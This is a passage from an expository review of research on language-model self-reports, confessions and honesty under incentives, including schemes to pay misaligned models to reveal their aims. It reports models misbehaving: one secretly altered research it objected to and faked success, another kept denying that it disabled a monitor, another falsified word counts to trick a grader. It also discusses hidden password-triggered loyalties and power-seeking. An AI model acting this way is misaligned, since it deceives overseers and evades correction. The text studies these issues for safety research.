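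Some researchers ask models to rate their own states, especially when assessing model welfare. According to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), welfare assessments in developers' model cards rely mainly on self-reports. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings on eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. During 100 ten-turn conversations per model, they repeatedly asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9, and compared its ratings with probes for the same states.

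Over a conversation, the models' ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Even where ratings were reliably related to probe readings taken before the question, those readings explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. Readings taken after the question explained 13.6% in such cases. The question shifted the reading by about three standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last answer. A rating therefore reflects the model's state after the question more than its state before it, and the researcher may have wanted to know about the earlier state.

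The ratings were also unspecific. A rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Artificially changing the state usually moved the rating in the expected direction, so the ratings are not entirely made up. The probes may also explain some of the poor match, since Martorell and Bianchi built them from responses in which models acted happy or sad on instruction.

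### Reports that become accurate during training

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026). They trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences over five attributes. Suppose one character, Gregor Samsa, gives a washing machine's noise a weight of −100 and its capacity a weight of +50, with both attributes measured from 0 to 1. A machine with noise 0.2 and capacity 0.4 scores 0, and one with noise 0.6 and capacity 1.0 scores −10, so he chooses the first. The model saw only choices like this in training and was never shown the weights.

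Atkinson and colleagues later asked it to state the weights, in a separate conversation where it could not see its earlier choices. Because the weights were random, it could not infer them from general knowledge either. They measured how well the stated weights correlated with those implied by its choices:

| Stage of training | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
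| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it chose, and it learned to report this without being trained to. Among the Qwen3 models tested this way, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, did so.

To find out why, Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights one layer at a time. The model that reported accurately depended on preferences stored five or six layers earlier in the network. They then took a smaller model that could not normally report its preferences and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Its reports became markedly more accurate. Training only later layers did not help. Perhaps the parts of the network that put things into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough.

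The researchers also compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not. They estimated which newly trained weights each model used for choosing and which it used for reporting. The overlap between these two sets of weights averaged 0.34 in the accurate group and 0.08 in the other. As a causal check, they kept only the weights most important for one task and tested the model on the other task. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many of these weights as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

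This test could in principle reveal whether a report is grounded even if nobody can check its content. For now, it works better for groups than for individual models. If the overlap scores were normally distributed, an accurate reporter would outscore an inaccurate one only about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues had also chosen groups that differed greatly in accuracy. Across 100 characters within a single model, overlap and accuracy correlated at only 0.20.

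### What could reconcile the results

The experiments test self-reports about different things. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its response to a single prompt in one pass through the network, so training can connect a report to that response. No single pass represents how often the model would give in across thousands of conversations. The model can report Gregor Samsa's preferences more easily than this frequency because it uses the same five weights in every choice.

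A model may also hold information that it has not learned to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked this during the training of OLMo 3, whose checkpoints are public. They altered the model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

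That figure depends on where researchers make the change. When Rubin and colleagues made it six layers later in the same finished model, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. A failure at one layer therefore does not show that a model can never report such changes. The choice of layer can explain only part of Ferrara's result, since he also tried six depths in three models without success. Success may also show less than it seems to, because the altered sentence leaves a trace so obvious that a probe can detect it with above-chance accuracy even in an untrained network.

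The results are thus compatible if models can report some internal facts that training has made available to their verbal answers, but lack general access to their internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Training can also tie reports more closely to the states they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that training on deliberately altered states makes models rely less on clues that merely accompany the state they report.

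A good test of this explanation would give copies of one model different tendencies, then ask each copy about itself and about AI in general. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, ran part of such a test. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure computer code, which made the models harmful in other ways too, and then retrained them on correct material. Scores run from 0 to 1:

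| Model | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings moved in the right direction, which is better than Blandfort and Pawar's results would suggest. But a model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself harmful because that is the wrong answer. This explanation is less plausible for the models trained on code, which also rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did. Vaugrante and colleagues did not ask the models about AI in general, so a more negative view of all AI systems could also explain the ratings.

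The trivia models' self-ratings were least reliable after retraining. Self-rated harmfulness fell by about 77%, but measured harmfulness fell by only 39%. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining had worked much better than it had.

### A misaligned model that does not know it

A *misaligned* model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, a speculative essay, argues that such a model may be unable to predict its own worst behavior. It might try to seize power only once it noticed an opportunity, or change its aims after long reflection. It might also have a secret loyalty that it doesn't know about until it sees a password that activates it. Until then, it could sincerely say that it expects to behave well, and a lie detector would not flag the statement.

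The essay's rough guess is that 4.5% of misaligned AIs would be in this position. This is the product of a 25% chance that a model cannot introspect on its values, a 30% chance that it cannot work them out by reflection, and a 60% chance that humans can discover them by research while the model cannot. The estimate may be too low, because a model that is bad at introspection may well be bad at reflection too. If the second chance were 60% for such models, the result would double to 9%. The estimate also leaves out models whose aims neither they nor humans understand, which an observer needs to worry about as well.

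A sincere denial of misalignment is stronger evidence of alignment when more misaligned models know they are misaligned. Suppose 10% of models are misaligned, every model says what it believes, and no aligned model wrongly suspects itself. This leaves aside models with a reason to hide what they know.

| Misaligned models that know it | Chance that a model is misaligned after it denies it |
|---|---|
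| None | 10% |
| Half | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 95.5% | 0.5% |

In the last row, which corresponds to the essay's guess, a sincere denial would be very reassuring. But that guess concerns future AIs, and the experiments of 2026 suggest that current models know much less about their own tendencies. Even a perfect lie detector could establish only that a denial is sincere, not that it is true. An observer who has a record of the model's behavior should read it or give it to another model, since Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside reader predicted behavior better than the model did. But the record will not reveal a loyalty that depends on a password nobody has entered yet.

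## Whether language models admit what they know, and when

A language model may deny or omit something it knows about itself. Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely tell such a denial from an honest mistake because they don't know what the model knows. In a game, they know what private information the model has because they supply it, along with a reason to mislead.

### Truth plus a constant

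Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's estimate to exceed it by a fixed bias. The researchers first ran four models for 12,000 messages, then extended the study to eight models and 39,569 messages. They measured informativeness on a scale from 0, where messages reveal nothing, to 1, where they reveal everything. These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which often ignored the required format:

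| Bias | Most ranges possible in equilibrium | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically stated the true number plus the bias, rather than the vague ranges that the theory predicts. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they would report 0.50 as 0.62. The receiver, a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, subtracted 0.12. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made hardly any difference.

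This is far more honest than equilibrium behavior, and it also left the models better off. At a bias of 0.12, a model that always adds 0.12 loses about 0.014 per message. If it used the two equilibrium ranges instead, it would lose about 0.050, because the receiver's estimates would become less accurate without becoming any higher on average. A model could have got exactly the estimate it wanted by adding 0.24 in a single message, since the receiver would still have subtracted only 0.12, but the models didn't do this. Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium rules out exact figures because senders would be tempted to exaggerate further in this way.

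Lack of skill is only part of the explanation. Four of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. When the prompt gave the number of ranges that equilibrium allows, these models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula, a textbook result, instead of working it out. When the prompt gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still regularly stated correct ones, in 9% to 35% of messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot show what models would do if being vague benefited them.

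### When the receiver can check some claims

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five models play a game that mixes cheap talk with evidence. The sender might be applying for a job, filing an insurance claim or selling a used car, and chooses which facts to state. The receiver can check only some of the statements. The sender loses some payoff for each statement it makes, and the receiver loses some for each check. The sender also incurs a penalty if a reliable check contradicts it.

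Mahmud and colleagues distinguish *fabrication*, a false statement about something the receiver could check, from *exaggeration*, a false statement about something the receiver could not check. They found that senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as claims became easier or harder to check, so the near-complete honesty in the simpler game is probably not a fixed trait of language models. We can't tell from this game whether the senders were more honest than theory predicts, because the game is too complex for anyone to calculate its equilibrium.

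Models that did well as senders often did badly as receivers, much like the students who were good at hiding low numbers but trusted silent senders too much. In one example, a sender filing an insurance claim reports a lab test and a diagnosis but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The receiver notices the omission and becomes pessimistic about the risk factors, but also takes it as a sign of severe symptoms, so it judges the claim too favorably. Receivers became harder to mislead when their prompts included a written guide that the researchers had based on the most successful games.

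### Waiting to be asked

Models also choose when to disclose their own conduct. Anthropic describes tests in which models objected to AI research they were asked to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work, let the run appear successful, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Several other models also made unauthorized changes but disclosed them.

A developer who learns of such a change only by asking may already have relied on the false result. The late admission is still better than a denial, and it is consistent with experiments in which people seem more willing to stay silent than to lie. A direct question rules out silence, but only if somebody thinks to ask it. Lie detectors have the same weakness. Anthropic notes in other research that they score only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

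Some models lie about what they have done even when asked. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, cite earlier tests in which OpenAI's o1 mostly kept denying that it had done anything wrong, such as disabling a monitoring system. They then tried to train a different model not to do this.

### Training models to confess

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In each one, the model answers a school-level factual question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. The model's first answer is correct in half of the dialogues and wrong in the rest. None of the dialogues mentions secret aims.

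Li and colleagues tested the trained model on four longer tasks. In one, it tutors a user while secretly instructed to get the user to open a suspicious link, with strict orders not to reveal this. An interrogator then asks whether it has a hidden goal. The answers were scored with a measure that reaches 1 if the model admits every hidden goal and never confesses to one it doesn't have. The trained model averaged 0.98, while the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0.

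When asked follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its secret instructions, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when it also had an innocent cover story it could use. The training changed what the model admitted, but it still carried out its secret instructions as often as before.

Because half of the training dialogues taught the model to give false answers, it also gave them elsewhere. When Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested it on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer, it got 43% wrong. They also tried training on the model's own mistakes instead of supplied wrong answers. A model trained this way got only 11% wrong, close to the original model's 9% in the same test, but it confessed much less. When ordered to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, it admitted to wrong answers only 5 percentage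 points more often than it disowned right ones. The gap was 48 points for the model trained on supplied wrong answers.

The side effect may be hard to separate from the benefit. The original GPT-4.1 already admitted almost every false answer when nobody told it to hide one, so there was little dishonesty to correct. Teaching it to give false answers made it less truthful, and Li and colleagues suggest that this gave the confession training more dishonesty to correct. When they trained only the confessions, most of the effect disappeared.

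A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the confessing version away from users. Li and colleagues had the trained model answer questions about work done by the original GPT-4.1. The trained model still revealed much more than the original did, but cover stories were now effective against it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) similarly puts an honest persona in a separate set of weights that stays switched off in normal use, so training the persona cannot change how the main model behaves.

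#### Rewarding the confession separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different method, in which the model gives its main answer and then writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. In one example, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It added false word counts to its sentences to trick the grader, then acknowledged in the confession that it had missed the target.

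In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. Because the total includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of misbehavior it failed to confess was higher. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, but less than 6% if it misbehaved in 80%. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

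Confessions still come only after someone asks for them. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* instead trains agents to report themselves whenever they behave deceptively, which could address problems nobody thought to ask about.

Simpler methods may do nearly as well. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making dishonest models tell the truth. The best were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception.

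### From small faults to hidden aims

Developers mainly want to know whether a model that learns to admit small faults would also admit to being misaligned. Li and colleagues caution that their model may not, because they gave it its secret aim in writing, whereas a misaligned model would probably acquire one in training and might not be able to describe it.

In Li and colleagues' tests, confessing also meant disobeying an order. When instructions from the developer and the user conflicted, the model followed the developer's 72% of the time before training and 61% after. Li and colleagues doubt that this drop is the main reason for the confessions, but it may have contributed. A model that acquired an aim in training might have no order to disobey. More encouragingly, according to the research program MATS's summary of the work on self-reporting agents, the reports carried over to agents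 that pursued misaligned goals without instructions to do so.

When researchers test models they have trained to hide something, the models may not know what they are supposed to be hiding. *Did you lie?* (2026) includes a Llama-3.3-70B trained to have a hidden objective, and warns that this model may be unable to report on itself. Similarly, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of models trained for such tests and found only limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A model that fails to confess in such a test may therefore be ignorant rather than dishonest.

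The incentives differ too. OpenAI's method does not penalize a model for admitting to a wrong word count. But a developer who learned that a model had a dangerous aim would presumably retrain or withdraw it, however the confession had been scored. A model that predicted this could admit every small fault and conceal the serious one, like the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth until she can gain more by lying than by keeping her reputation.

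Confession training could still work on such a model if it makes confessing a habit rather than a calculated choice. Li and colleagues' results suggest a habit, since training on trivia carried over to secrets the model had been instructed to keep. However, the model gave up nothing it had any evident reason to value when it disobeyed those instructions.

### Admissions that are not true

Models also confess to things that aren't true. *Did you lie?* put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and trained behavior to an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B. Four of its answers were false confessions, including one that it had a hidden objective. An auditor who treated any confession as proof would have judged this model misaligned.

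Even a moderate rate of false admissions can make true ones hard to recognize. Suppose 10% of models are misaligned, 60% of those admit it, and 20% of the others falsely say the same. Out of 1,000 models, 60 truthfully say they are misaligned and 180 falsely say so, which means only 25% of the models that say it are misaligned. If the developer can check admissions and reduce the rate of false ones from 20% to 1%, there are only nine false admissions and the share rises to 87%.

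Denials are weak evidence whether or not admissions are checked. Under the first set of numbers, 40 misaligned models and 720 others deny being misaligned, so a denial lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 5%. Checking admissions lowers it only to 4.3%, because the same 40 misaligned models still deny it.

The rate of false admissions matters most if misalignment is rare. Li and colleagues' model made false admissions in at most 1% of cases, but they tested equal numbers of runs with and without a hidden goal. If only one model in 100 had a hidden goal, and 98% of those models admitted it while 1% of the others falsely did so, only about half of the admissions would be true.

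Asking again helps only if false admissions vary from one attempt to the next. It is more useful to ask for something the developer can test, such as a phrase that triggers the hidden behavior or the location of sabotaged code. The developer can then rely mostly on the test result instead of the model's claim. However, a model could still fake misalignment by misbehaving whenever someone tried the phrase.

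### Paying a model to come forward

Developers could also reward a misaligned model for admitting its aims. A model that expects to fail if it acts on those aims might prefer a modest, certain reward to a small chance of achieving them in full. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, which builds on an earlier essay, *Making deals with early schemers*, suggests that the reward could be computing time or money for causes the model chooses.

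Paying for every admission would attract false ones. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose payment raises the share of misaligned models that come forward from 60% to 90%, but also raises false admissions from 20% to 50%:

| What the developer pays for | Misaligned after an admission | Misaligned after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 5.3% |
| Any admission | 17% | 2.2% |
| Only admissions that pass a check (false ones fall to 1%) | 91% | 1.1% |

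With a check, payment makes both answers more informative. Denials become more reassuring because most misaligned models now have a reason to speak up.

In a small 2025 tournament, the organizers offered several models shares of a $100 prize for reporting their own misalignment, with larger shares for important and convincing evidence. Claude and GPT models replied that they were not misaligned. Two Gemini models claimed a reward for faults such as making things up and producing biased text on request. The organizers accepted these reports as valid but minor. They donated to AI safety research at one model's request and tested the other for bias at its request.

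The money may have had little effect on the answers. In trial runs, the organizers told models that the offer was a test and that nobody would pay, and the models behaved much as they did when the offer was real. Models from other developers described some of the same faults but called them limitations, so the companies may just have taught their models different definitions of misalignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro even reported its wish for the prize as a form of scheming, so a reward for interesting faults can easily produce them.

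#### What a model gains by waiting

When a misaligned model should accept an offer depends on what it expects to gain by staying hidden. For example, it might see a 5% chance of achieving an aim it values at 100, so staying hidden is worth 5 to it. Developers then offer a reward that it values at 20. The model accepts if it thinks they are more than 25% likely to deliver the reward.

The prospect of being replaced by a successor with different aims lowers that threshold. If there is a 40% chance of this happening before the model can act, silence is worth only 3, and a 15% chance of payment is enough. If the successor would share the model's aims, replacement doesn't reduce the value of silence, and the threshold stays at 25%.

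A model might also wait for a more believable offer. Suppose it sees a 30% chance of being paid today, which makes the reward worth 6, but expects that chance to double within a year as developers build a record of paying. Leaving aside any chance to act in the meantime, waiting is worth 12 if the model is still in use, or 7.2 after allowing for a 40% chance of replacement, so it waits. But developers might discover its aims by other means first, and would then have no reason to pay for the information. If there were an even chance of that, waiting would be worth 3.6 and the model would do better to accept now. Developers who plan to improve their offers could discourage waiting by promising early volunteers the better terms too.

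#### Whether the model believes the promise

A model has good reason to doubt such an offer. As Redwood Research points out, people control what models see and remember, and developers routinely test them in invented situations. A model that gave up evidence against itself might find that the promised payment was just part of an experiment. The essay proposes three policies:

- Developers never deceive models about deals, and never stage fake offers that resemble real ones.
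- They choose a particular phrase and always tell the truth when it appears in a prompt. They filter it out of users' messages so that nobody else can use it.
- They promise to compensate a model later if it helped them against its own interests, especially if they had deceived it. They keep the records needed to work out what they owe.

The first policy rules out some useful experiments, including cheap tests of whether models would accept a deal, though developers could still run these tests if they actually paid, as the tournament's organizers did. The second lets developers stage scenarios without the phrase, but a model has to learn which phrase is genuine from material that developers largely control. The third relies on the promise of a reward in the distant future. Redwood Research expects future AI systems to be very good at reconstructing the past, which would let developers find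 and reward good deeds that nobody noticed at the time, but a model may not share that confidence.

None of these policies makes a developer's promise binding. They give the model a reason to believe the promise only if the developer would lose something by breaking it, such as the trust of later models that learn what happened. Reputation usually works this way, and it works better if outsiders can see whether developers keep their promises.

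### An AI that cannot promise to keep quiet

Honest disclosure can hurt the people an AI is trying to help. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker doesn't know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and none. The payoffs depend on the attack and on the defender's strength:

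| Attack | Strong defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff against a strong defender | Weak defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Minor | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Major | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |

Without an AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so he chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2.

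The next case adds an AI that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and wants the defender to do well. If the defender is strong, the AI reveals this and the attacker stays away. If the AI says nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender is equally likely to be strong and get 3 or weak and get −10, for an average of −3.5.

This is unraveling again, with a much worse outcome for the sender's side. When buyers draw the same inference about a silent seller, good sellers gain as much as bad ones lose, but here a strong defender gains 1 from disclosure and a weak one loses 12. The defender would be better off if the AI could promise in advance never to speak. But once the AI knows the defender is strong, it does better by breaking the promise, because an attacker who expected the AI to speak would respond to silence with a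 major attack.

A private message can also cause this harm. In another example, a defender can guess which of two equally likely states is the true one, or decline to guess. A wrong guess would be disastrous, so without an AI she declines, and the attacker's best response gives her a payoff of 3. If an AI can privately tell her the state, she can guess safely. The attacker never sees the message, but he knows she would receive it, so he expects a correct guess and switches to an action that works better against one. Her payoff falls to 2.

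Mattsson and colleagues note that a commitment to say nothing would restore the original outcome in both examples. A developer might make such a commitment by training a model to refuse certain questions from everyone, but it would work only if attackers believed that the defender could not get around the restriction.

Doubt about what the AI knows can also prevent the harm. The reason is the same as in Dye's model, where a silent seller may be ignorant rather than hiding bad news. In the first example, suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI has assessed the defender. After silence, he puts the chance that she is weak at 67%. He needs more than 75% to prefer a major attack, so he launches a minor one. The defender then gets 3 if the AI can show that she is strong and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.25, which is better than having no AI. The advantage lasts until the attacker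 thinks the AI is more than two-thirds likely to know whether she is strong.
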